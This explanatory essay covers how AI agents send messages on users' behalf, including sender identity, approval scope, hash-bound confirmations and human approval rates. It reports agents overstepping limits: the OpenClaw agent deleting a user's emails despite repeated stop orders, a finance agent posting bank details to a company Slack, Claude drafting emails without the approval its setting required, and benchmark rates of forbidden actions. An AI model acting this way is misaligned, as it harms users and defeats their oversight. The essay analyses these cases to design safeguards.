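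Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, ran several personal agents on Grok Bot, a service from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. One of them, named "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. Mac wanted a monthly summary of his finances and told the agent to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". The first summary went to "Exec-team", a channel on his company's Slack, the chat service his staff used. Heaton (2026) retells the story from Business Insider's report in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*.

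Mint reports that the post showed the CEO's checking and savings balances, construction costs for a house project, and regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. Other executives could read it for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*.

The accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Mac wrote that the agent "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and Mint attributes this to chat groups with similar names. Heaton adds that Mac had connected his work Slack to one agent and that all his agents shared the same underlying connections. In Heute's version, the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with a second agent that did, and the second agent took the title "CFO" as a reason to post in the executives' channel. In all these accounts, the mistake happened at the lookup stage, when an agent matched a description to a destination,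 and no attacker was involved.

The reports don't mention Mac being asked to approve the post. A prompt that only asked "Post to Exec-team?" might not have helped, because that is very close to the name he had chosen himself. Dividing recipients into people inside and outside the organisation would have been misleading, because everyone in the channel was a colleague. Colleagues are insiders for a company memo but outsiders for Mac's bank balance, so a useful division has to depend on who is allowed to see the information.

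A plain count of recipients would have worked here, though it usually doesn't. Mac expected one human reader, so any larger number would have been wrong. The confirmation prompt would have needed to count the channel's members and name both the channel and the company's Slack.

The post also appeared under Mac's own name. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, quotes his description of the incident, which ends "As me." His head of product saw the post in the executives' channel and assumed Mac, the chief executive, had meant to share the company's balance.

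## Sender identity: whose account, whose name and whose authority

People judge a message partly by the name above it, as Mac's head of product did. The preview of the volunteer email had one line for this, "From: Janet Pryce <janet@charity.example>", and a note that it was the charity worker's own account. That line can hide five separate things:

- the account that sends the message, meaning the mailbox the software is connected to
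- the address that recipients see
- the display name beside the address, here "Janet Pryce"
- the address that receives replies
- the person or agent that wrote the text

All five refer to Janet when she writes an email and sends it from her own account, but any of them can differ from the others when an agent sends it.

### Author, sender and reply address

The email standard RFC 5322, *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), has three fields for sender information. "From" is the mailbox of whoever is responsible for writing the message, and "Sender" is the mailbox of whoever transmits it. If a secretary sends a message for her manager, the manager's address belongs in "From" and the secretary's in "Sender". "Reply-To" gives the address where the author wants replies. Without it, replies normally go to the "From" address.

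The standard recommends leaving out "Sender" when the author also sends the message, so a missing "Sender" field means that the author and sender are the same person. Suppose Janet's agent writes to the volunteers from the address of the charity's director, Helen Marsh, and adds no "Sender" field. The header then identifies Helen to the recipients' software as both author and sender. Resnick advises against putting any mailbox in "From" that doesn't belong to an author.

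The display name is free text, so "Helen Marsh <janet@charity.example>" is a valid sender line. Mail programs on phones often hide the address, so some volunteers would see only "Helen Marsh".

The author is less clear when an agent drafts the text. The standard's definition covers a "system" as well as a person, so the agent could be the author because it chose the words. Janet could also be the author because she asked for the message and will answer for it, much as a manager is the author of a letter her secretary drafted. This second interpretation is closer to how people use email, but it is hard to defend if Janet never read the text.

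### "Send as" and "send on behalf of"

Workplace mail systems let one person send from another person's address. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes two permissions for this. Under "Send on Behalf", the volunteers would see that Janet Pryce sent the message on behalf of Helen Marsh. Under "Send As", they would see only Helen Marsh's name.

Helen can grant Janet "Send on Behalf" permission herself, but only an administrator can grant "Send As". If Janet has both, "Send As" always applies, according to Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online*. Her message then appears to come from Helen alone, although nobody chose that for this message.

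The harness can show in the preview that the email will carry Helen's name, but it may not be able to determine whether Janet's will appear too. When software uses Microsoft's service to send from Helen's address, it supplies only the "From" address, and the service fills in the sender according to Janet's permissions. The software can't look up those permissions in advance because Microsoft doesn't currently offer a way to query them through the same interface. An administrator could enter this information in the agent's settings. Otherwise, the preview should state that it's unknown whether Janet's name will appear.

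### The same email from three addresses

Suppose the agent has picked the right list this time and is about to tell 62 people that Saturday starts at 10. The message ends with "Thank you for your help" and the name "Janet".

If the message comes from Janet's own address, the volunteers will assume she wrote it, or at least decided to send it. Some will reply that they can't come before 11, or ask whether the van is still leaving at 8. These replies reach Janet, who runs the rota and can answer them.

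From Helen's address, the same words look more important. Volunteers who rarely hear from the director may wonder why she is writing about a start time, and the name "Janet" at the bottom will puzzle them further. Helen gets the question about the van and knows nothing about it. She may not have a copy of the email, because if the agent sends it through Janet's account, Microsoft's service saves the copy in Janet's "Sent Items" folder by default. Helen could first learn about the email from a reply. Setting "Reply-To" to Janet's address would send the questions to Janet, but the volunteers would still think Helen had written to them.

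The agent could also have its own address, such as "Volunteer Assistant <assistant@charity.example>". This shows most accurately where the words came from. But volunteers may take the message for an automatic notice or a scam, since they have never had mail from that address. They could also read "Volunteer Assistant" as a person's job title. Someone also has to answer the replies. If nobody reads the agent's mailbox, a volunteer who writes that she is ill will still be on the rota on Saturday. If the agent answers her, she may believe she has told Janet.

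Janet's address is the best choice for this email, provided she has read the message. An agent's own address is better for routine notices, as long as the message names the person responsible and replies go to someone who can deal with them.

### How an agent picks the wrong sender

A person who opens Helen's mailbox to write an email usually knows whose mailbox it is. But an agent may have several accounts connected at once, and the request "tell the volunteers" doesn't specify which one to use. Janet might have connected her own mailbox, then the charity's general one, and then Helen's because she arranges Helen's meetings. If the software defaults to the most recently connected account, it will send the volunteers an email from Helen's address.

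The tool call may not specify the sending account at all. In sample code from Nylas, the tool for sending email accepts a recipient, a subject and a body, and the developer's server adds a separate identifier that determines whose mailbox the message leaves from. This prevents the model from switching to another account by writing a different address. But a preview that only copied the tool call's arguments would omit the sender, so the preview has to get the sender from the server's record of the connection.

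Microsoft's interface can also hide the choice of sender, because it sends from the mailbox the software is using unless a field specifies another address. An agent that meant to use the charity's general address but omitted that field would send from Janet's. The email would look normal to her because she expects to see her own name.

### Access and authority

The mail server can check only access, which is what the mail system allows, and not authority, which is what the owner of a name has agreed that others may say in it. If Janet has no permission for an address, Microsoft's service refuses the message with an error, so the harmful mistakes happen with addresses she is technically allowed to use.

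Helen may have agreed to "Send As" so that Janet could accept invitations while Helen was on holiday. The permission doesn't record that purpose or end when the holiday does, and it also allows an email to every volunteer.

An agent's access can also be much wider than that of the person using it. Microsoft notes that an application can send mail as any user in the organisation if an administrator gives it a certain permission. An agent with that permission could write as Helen, the treasurer or a trainee, even if none of them had individually given it access.

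Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name*, argues that permission to read someone's mail shouldn't automatically include permission to write in their name. Her example is the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant, Instinct, sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. Stanton described the email as innocuous, but Vogel, who heads the AI governance group EqualAI, still considers it a breach of trust. That seems right, since Stanton had no chance to object, whatever the email contained.

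A confirmation solves Stanton's problem, because she is both the reviewer and the owner of the name. It doesn't solve Helen's. Janet can approve the text and the recipients, but her click doesn't give her Helen's authority. If Janet doesn't already have it, the agent should either ask Helen or use another address. (Whether an earlier instruction from Helen is enough depends on what an approval covers.)

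The preview can at least make the problem visible. For an email from Helen's address, the sender line might expand to this:

```
Recipients see:    Helen Marsh <helen@charity.example>
                   They may not see that you sent it.
Sends through:     your account (Janet Pryce)
Replies go to:     Helen Marsh. You will not receive them.
Written by:        AI agent, at your request
AI label:          none

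This email uses another person's name.
Has Helen agreed to this message?

[Use my address instead]     [Ask Helen]     [Refuse]
```

One line is enough for a message from Janet's own account. Reviewers would soon skip five lines if they appeared on every email, so the software should show all five only when some part of the sender identity isn't the reviewer's own.

### Whether to tell recipients about the agent

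One reason to tell recipients that an agent sent a message is that they can then decide how far to trust it and whether to check with a person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give similar reasons for disclosure, including informed decisions and less overreliance on AI. It also matters who reads the reply. The volunteer who writes back that she is ill might be happy to tell Janet that but not a piece of software.

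Disclosure also helps when something goes wrong. A volunteer who receives a strange message from "Janet" may blame Janet or ignore her next email. If the message says that an agent sent it for Janet, the volunteer has a better idea of what happened and whom to ask.

On the other hand, people have long sent letters that someone else drafted, and few recipients expect to be told. If Janet has read the email and stands by it, an AI label doesn't help the recipient judge whether the start time is correct, and it could mislead them by suggesting that nobody checked. People may also stop noticing labels if they appear on every message that software helped to write. The European Commission calls this risk "banner blindness" and asks for disclosures in proportion to the context.

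Much of the disagreement comes from treating writing and sending as the same act. An agent that drafts an email for Janet to check does roughly what a secretary does, and disclosing the agent's role seems optional once she has read and approved the email. The case for disclosure is much stronger when the agent sends messages without review or answers replies as "Janet", because the recipients believe they are dealing with her. I think that case holds even for routine messages, such as one about a start time.

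### US law on accurate headers

The U.S. CAN-SPAM Act, which regulates commercial email, bans materially false or misleading header information (*Other protections for users of commercial electronic mail*). A "From" line complies if it accurately identifies any person who initiated the message. However, even a technically accurate header violates the ban if the sender gained access to the sending address under false pretences.

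The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act, tells businesses that the "From" and "Reply-To" information must identify the person or business that initiated the message. This header rule does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so an email that an agent wrote and sent from Janet's address at her request would seem to comply, with or without an AI label. An advertisement sent under Helen's name without her knowledge would be more doubtful, although the charity could argue that the "From" line identified the organisation behind the message.

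The header rule covers commercial messages and "transactional or relationship" messages, such as an update on an order. A note telling unpaid volunteers when to start doesn't advertise anything or concern a transaction, so it looks like what the FTC calls "other" content, which the Act doesn't cover. An email selling tickets to the charity's gala could well be covered. The penalty can reach $53,088 per email, so a wrong header in a bulk send can be expensive. A business remains responsible when it hires another company to send its marketing, and probably also when it gives the job to an agent.

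### The EU's disclosure duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design those systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI. The European Commission counts agents that manage correspondence among these systems. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. One of the Commission's examples is an email with an AI label at the top. A generic reference to an "assistant" is too ambiguous on its own, so the address "Volunteer Assistant" would not be enough.

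The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out when the guidelines were still a draft. The duty falls on the provider, so a charity that only uses a bought-in agent doesn't have it, but one that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name can.

The most important limit for confirmations is an exception for AI text that people have "properly reviewed and sent" as the main parties to the conversation. If Janet and her volunteers were in Ireland, an email that the agent sent under a standing permission would probably need the label, but one that she read and released with the "Send" button probably wouldn't, even though the agent's software transmits it. If she clicked without reading, the exception would be harder to claim, because the European Commission warns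 that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty. The provider has to design for these cases without knowing how carefully Janet reads.

A separate transparency duty applies to organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Private correspondence doesn't count as published, so the duty almost certainly doesn't cover an email to 62 volunteers. emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run* (2026) similarly treats routine marketing copy as generally outside the duty, and newsletters that work as public-interest publications as closer to it. Breaches of the transparency rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

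A charity that sends an AI-written newsletter about, say, a local health scare doesn't have to label it as AI-written if someone reviews the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission says the reviewer has to examine the substance and check the facts, so a quick approval or a spelling check isn't enough. If the AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

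## What an approval covers, and what makes it hold

Janet, the charity worker, approves an email, and the software sends it later. In the meantime, the agent may fix a typo, someone may join the list, or the mail service may fail. The software has to check whether the email it is about to send is still the one she approved, and that depends first on what her approval covered.

### This message, this kind of message or the whole task

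Suppose Janet sees the prompt "Allow the agent to email volunteers?" and clicks "Yes" while thinking about Saturday's start time. The software could store this as permission for one email, for any email to volunteers, or for any action the agent determines is needed for Saturday. She can't tell which from the screen. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found a similar gap in their review of web agents, between the authorisation users select in an interaction and the broader one that takes effect.

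For email, the safest default is to treat an approval as permission to send this text once, to these addresses, from this account. Some broader permissions are still reasonable. For example, Janet could let the agent send reminders from her own address to people who have accepted an invitation, until the end of December, because she can predict fairly well what that will allow.

She can't do this for a permission that covers "sending messages" in general. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with such categories, in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them. The category "send or publish information" included both kinds, as did spending and deletion. Always allowing sending would therefore have let unwanted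 messages out, and always blocking it would have stopped necessary ones. The researchers built this mixture into the script, but ordinary email is similarly mixed.

Approving a whole task has the same weakness as approving a plan, because the agent makes the risky choices afterwards. "Get everything ready for Saturday" might include an email to the volunteers, an order for sandwiches and a letter to the council.

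### When the user asked for the email in the first place

Janet's request for this email sometimes counts as approval to send it. If she writes "Email Sam at this address and tell him Saturday starts at 10", her request fixes the recipient and nearly all the text, so a confirmation adds little. But "Tell the volunteers" leaves the agent to choose the list, and Janet can't have approved that choice before it was made.

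The same test applies to Helen, the director whose address Janet can use. If Helen said "Tell Saturday's volunteers about the new start time in my name", her approval covers the email even though Janet's agent writes the words. She hasn't approved the email if she only said "Use my address for invitations while I'm away".

Michael and Roesner found that Claude created email drafts without asking under its "Needs approval" setting, so it seems to have treated the user's request as an approval. Their tests, in late May and early June 2026, also covered Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Using accounts created for the tests, they gave the chatbots access to a test mailbox and the desktop agents access to a folder. They tried each available permission setting on tasks such as drafting and sending an email. Finally, they revoked the permissions to check whether the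 agents lost access.

A line in the browser's log marked Claude's call to create a draft as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude claimed it had inferred permission from the user's request. The behaviour was reproduced at least three times in June and July and reported to Anthropic on 2 July. Anthropic may have changed it since.

Claude's explanation isn't strong evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason for something that other software decided. The log is better evidence, and Michael and Roesner conclude from it that a second model sometimes approves actions under this setting without telling the user. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't choose to be asked every time.

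Someone who asks for a draft wants one, but it would be dangerous to treat a request to send something as approval to send it. The agent acts only because somebody has asked it for something, so if a request counts as approval, "Needs approval" never has any effect.

The other products had different problems with scope. ChatGPT's chat mode needed permission to use Gmail, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, could open Gmail there without any permission setting, so a restriction on chat mode didn't cover agent mode. In Claude Cowork, permission to read or delete files in a folder didn't carry over to a new session, but it was still active if the user reopened the old session weeks later. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app.

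Research prototypes are often no better at this. Of the 21 permission systems in the survey, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others learn from each "allow" or "deny" but give users no way to prevent or undo that learning. In such a system, Janet's approval of one newsletter could become a lasting policy she never chose.

### What can change after the approval

Suppose the agent now has the right list, with 62 people on it, and Janet approves the email on Thursday afternoon.

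**The agent edits the text.** Suppose it adds a missing comma after Janet approves the message. Janet wouldn't object, but a one-character edit can also change "10 am" to "10 pm". Software can't reliably tell harmless edits from harmful ones, so the simplest sound rule is that any edit by the agent needs a new approval. The second request can be short, with the change highlighted. If Janet edits the text herself on the approval screen and then clicks "Send", her click covers the change because she has seen the new text.

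**Three people join the list.** Janet's approval covers the original 62 addresses. The software can send those 62 emails and tell her about the three new people, or hold everything and ask again. If the email gives a start time, sending is usually better, as long as somebody tells the other three. Janet could also approve a broader rule, such as "everyone on Saturday's rota when this goes out", and the screen should then make clear that the number of recipients may change.

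If someone opts out after she approves, the software should apply the opt-out without asking her, since she can't overrule it. It should still tell her, so she can reach that person some other way.

**The reviewer answers two days later.** The agent asks on Thursday, and Janet finds the question on Saturday at 11 am. The text and recipients are unchanged, but the shift began an hour ago. A pending question therefore needs an expiry time, and so does an approval that the software hasn't used yet. A fixed period, such as 24 hours, is easy to build but would work badly for this email if Janet answered late on Friday night. It is better to base the limit on what the message is about, such as 8 pm the day before the shift. When the time runs out, the software should leave the email unsent and tell Janet.

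**The send fails.** The mail service stops responding after 40 copies. Janet's approval covers one copy for each person, so the software may send the remaining 22 without asking. It must not start again from the top, because 40 people would get the email twice. If the connection breaks before the service can confirm that it accepted a copy, the software doesn't know whether that copy was sent. It should check the service's records before it tries again. If it still can't tell, it should ask Janet, who may well prefer to risk sending a duplicate than to risk a volunteer coming at the wrong time. Purchases raise the same issue, and OpenAI's *Release notes* warn users of ChatGPT's payment feature that approval alone doesn't confirm an order.

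### Binding an approval to one exact email

Binding is the technical guarantee that an approval works only for the action shown on the screen. Researchers have found that the action that runs can differ from the one a person approved, so developers shouldn't assume that the two match.

The harness first looks up the list, applies the opt-outs, fills in the template and stores the finished copies. It also stores the sending account, the reply address, the subject, the time of sending and the contents of any attachments. The contents are needed because the agent could replace "rota.pdf" with another file of the same name. The harness then builds the preview from this record, so Janet sees what it has stored.

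Next, the harness calculates a fingerprint of each copy with a hash function, a standard procedure that turns data of any length into a short string. The same data always gives the same string. If anyone changes a single character, the string will almost certainly be completely different, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second email with the same fingerprint. When Janet clicks "Send", the harness stores her approval with the fingerprints:

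```
JANET PRYCE CLICKED "SEND TO 62 PEOPLE"
Thursday 12 November, 17:04

From:             janet@charity.example
Subject:          Saturday 14 November: 10 am start
Attachments:      none
Valid until:      Friday 13 November, 20:00
Valid for:        one copy per person

FINGERPRINTS (62, shortened here)

   Amina Yusuf       3b9e...71c4
   Ben Okafor        e04a...9d2f
   [60 more]
```

Just before a copy leaves, the harness calculates its fingerprint again. Let $A$ be the set of approved fingerprints, $D$ the set of those already delivered, $H$ the hash function, and $T$ the expiry time. The harness may send a copy $m$ at time $t$ only if

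$$H(m) \in A, \qquad H(m) \notin D, \qquad t \le T$$

The first condition fails if the agent has edited the text. It also fails for a new recipient, because the fingerprint covers the recipient's address. The second condition prevents duplicates after a failed send, as long as the harness has a record of which copies arrived. The third guards against an answer that comes too late. If the text or recipient differs, or the approval has expired, the harness holds the copy and asks Janet again. It skips any copy that has already arrived.

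One fingerprint for the whole batch would be simpler. But then a single opt-out would change the fingerprint and block the other 61 copies. With separate fingerprints, the software can leave one person out without a new approval. (It should do this only for opt-outs. If the agent drops 40 people for reasons of its own, Janet needs to know before the rest go out.)

The program that hands the email to the mail service has to do the check, and the agent must have no other way to send, such as its own password for the mailbox. It also helps if that program sends the stored copy instead of asking the agent to write the email again, since a language model may word it differently.

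Binding covers only what is in the record. If the email links to a shared document, someone can rewrite the document after Janet approves and the fingerprint won't change. If the email goes to a group address, the mail server looks up the group's members when the message arrives. The harness can avoid this by sending to the individual addresses. If Janet approves the wrong list, binding only ensures that the email goes to exactly the people on it.

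### A rule in words and a stop in software

Many users rely on telling the agent to wait, which is a much weaker safeguard. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway.

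Yue was messaging the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals. It carried on, and a comment in one of its commands mentioned a "nuclear option" for older messages. She ran to the computer where it was working and killed its processes by hand. By the agent's count, it had archived or trashed hundreds of emails, which is easier to undo than sending a message.

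Yue thinks the inbox was too large. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. She believes the summary left out her instruction, but she wasn't certain that this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand and thought she might have missed one. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which had made her overconfident.

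Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply, which begins "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the reply doesn't show that the model had access to it while deleting. The agent then apologised and added to its memory file a "hard rule" that it must show the plan, get explicit approval and then execute. The rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is still text that the model has to read and follow.

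An enforced stop doesn't depend on the model's memory. If the harness holds every call to the delete tool, a model that has forgotten the instruction can propose hundreds of deletions and none will run. Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access to her mail would have been enough.

Rules written in words can cover things that software has no category for. "Don't bother anyone who has just had a baby" is a good instruction, but no mail server could enforce it. It makes sense to use written rules for judgments like this and software to block the few actions that must never run without approval. The stop button should also be in software, since Yue's messages reached the agent as more text to interpret.

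### What developers want their models to do

Even with an enforced stop, the agent decides what to propose and when to raise a doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how their models should behave in such situations.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) separates two ways that an agent can go wrong. It may misunderstand the task or be misled by a third party, so it should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It may also understand the task but make a mistake in carrying it out, so it should control side effects and stay within bounds. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the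 main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* don't concern confirmations.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says the model should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", look for the most plausible meaning, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a programmer asks for help with one bug, for example, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds nine volunteer records with no first name should tell Janet and leave the records alone. If a forwarded email contains the line "please copy in the whole branch", the constitution would also have Claude treat that line as information about the email, not as an instruction from Janet.

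The two approaches could lead to different results for the volunteer email. Suppose the agent finds only one list, "Volunteers (UK)". It may see no genuine ambiguity, because the name fits the request, and send the email without asking. Under OpenAI's wording, the agent would consider what depends on its assumption. If "the volunteers" means the local ones, thousands of people will get an email that isn't for them. That risk is a better reason to ask than perceived ambiguity, since an agent can be quite sure of a wrong interpretation. A careful reader of Anthropic's document could reach the same result by arguing that emailing the national list would be interpreting a remark about one shift too liberally.

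Askell and colleagues are also more explicit about the harm too much caution can do, and insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but think clear rules are most useful where errors are serious enough that predictability is critical. A bulk email seems to meet that condition. They also don't want Claude to undermine people with proper authority who tell it to stop an action.

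Both documents describe what the companies intend. Anthropic acknowledges that its model's behaviour may not always match those intentions, and in OpenAI's own tests, an earlier agent sometimes acted without asking for confirmation when it should have.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do things the user hasn't authorised. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authorisation. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which specific actions the instruction didn't authorise. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, which doesn't authorise it to post there from the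 user's account.

They turned the cases into 286 tasks in a simulated environment, 44 of them close to the originals and 242 variations. The environment didn't block the forbidden action, and the agent could always complete the task without it. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered information. The researchers ran every task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

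Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low). Agents took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs where they finished the job, and a user who judges by the result would miss these.

Each task contains some pressure that might lead an agent to take a forbidden action. Examples include a phrase with two plausible readings, such as "the volunteers", and a volume of material so large that the agent loses an early detail, which is roughly Yue's account of her inbox. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures like these led to forbidden actions in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions planted by a third party, so defences against attackers leave much of the problem unsolved.

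The 19.2% rate comes from tasks that the researchers built from known failures and added pressure to, so it isn't an estimate for everyday errands. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised is therefore too strong. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other ways an agent overstepped. The runs lasted only about five minutes, and a model was used to judge them. A person who checked 100 runs reached the same verdict on 97.

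Scope can be hard to judge. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent adds the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human judge thought this exceeded the instruction, while the model treated it as helpful context. Janet and her agent could easily differ in the same way over whether an email about a start time may mention who else is working.

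Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when the agent asked. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal and never got tired, whereas Zhang and colleagues note that real people may be unavailable, change their minds, or be influenced by how an agent frames its request.

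### Wording the question

The agent's wording therefore deserves some care. Suppose the agent is about to use the national list of 4,812 people. A poor request looks like this:

```
I've written a short, friendly email to let the volunteers
know that Saturday starts at 10. Shall I send it?

[Yes]     [No]
```

Like the agent's summary of the same email, this request is accurate but doesn't name the list, so Janet will probably click "Yes". A better request starts with the fact most likely to change her mind:

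```
You said "the volunteers". This list has 4,812 people.

   Volunteers (UK)               4,812 people, all branches
   Volunteers (Saturday rota)       62 people

No email has gone out yet. Who should get it?

[The 62 on the rota]     [All 4,812]     [Nobody]
```

As in any preview, the numbers should come from the harness's own lookup, not the agent's summary. The buttons are labeled with their consequences, so Janet has to choose an audience instead of just agreeing. Even if the agent doesn't notice the odd number, the harness can add the first line whenever a list is many times larger than the ones she usually writes to.

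An agent should also ask for approval of one action at a time. "I'll email the volunteers and move the shift to 10 in the rota. OK?" invites a single "yes" to two actions. Zhang and colleagues told their simulated user to separate the parts of such messages and never let agreement to one imply consent to another. Busy people don't do this reliably, so the agent should separate the parts before asking.

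When Janet clicks "The 62 on the rota", she is choosing the recipients. She hasn't yet seen the finished email, so the harness shouldn't store her click as approval to send it. Her choice goes back to the agent, which writes a new tool call with the shorter list. The harness then freezes the email, shows her the preview and waits for her to click "Send to 62 people".

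## Whether people read what they approve

The harness can record that Janet clicked "Send to 62 people" at 17:04 on Thursday, but not whether she read the preview first. If she didn't, showing her the recipients and sender made no difference to the volunteers.

Developers usually know the approval rate, the share of proposed actions that people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, which may well be true but can't be established from an approval rate.

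### Why an approval rate proves little

If 3% of an agent's proposed actions deserve refusal, a reviewer who catches all of them and refuses nothing else will approve 97%. A much worse reviewer can end up with the same rate. Suppose only one action in 1,000 deserves refusal. This reviewer catches 13.6% of the bad actions and refuses about 3% of the sound ones, perhaps because she has changed her mind or wants different wording. Over 10,000 prompts, the two reviewers compare like this:

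| | Perfect reviewer | Poor reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that deserve refusal | 300 | 10 |
| Bad actions refused | 300 | 1 |
| Sound actions refused | 0 | 300 |
| Actions approved | 9,700 | 9,699 |

Let $p$ be the share of actions that deserve refusal, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the rate of false refusals. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - pc - (1 - p)f$$

The developer knows the left side of this equation but none of the three quantities on the right. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random, without looking at the screen, also approves 97% of them, however good or bad the agent is.

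Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting a wrong action among ordinary ones and counting how many people refuse it. They should also count refusals of correct actions, since a person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

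Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, and the other 910 approved it. An automated check blocked the same command 89% of the time. With this many testers, chance could move the catch rate by about two percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the low rate.

About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

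It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it's unclear how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising the danger. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, those who had already answered 50 prompts were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

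### How far the result carries over

Anthropic had a reason to want a low figure, because it published the study to explain why Claude Code would by default stop asking people about each action and rely on the automated check. Still, refusals are easy to count, and an outside vendor counted them. An independent replication with published commands would be more useful than further argument about motives.

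Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the automated check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for important infrastructure. The tester study measured how a large group of people reviewed in practice, so its results don't rule out a careful minority doing much better.

A more serious objection is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command in a test environment, so some may have seen the danger and approved it anyway. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

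Some evidence also comes from real projects. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. So people probably approved some of these actions even with their own work at stake. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and some users may have had a standing rule that allowed the action without a prompt.

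Commands are also harder to read than emails. People need no training to understand "This Saturday, 14 November, we start at 10 am," but "python3 setup.py" looks routine, and approving it runs whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traces 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

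This objection is only partly convincing, because the planted commands were meant to be clearly dangerous and the testers had come to do coding work. Readability also wouldn't have prevented the mistake in the original volunteer email, because the wrong list had a readable name, "Volunteers (all)".

People did much better with plain language in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experiment with a scripted day of 18 actions. One group of 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each action from a short description such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". They refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the day's goals and about 6% of those that served the goals. Overall they approved 73% of the actions, far less than Claude Code's users did.

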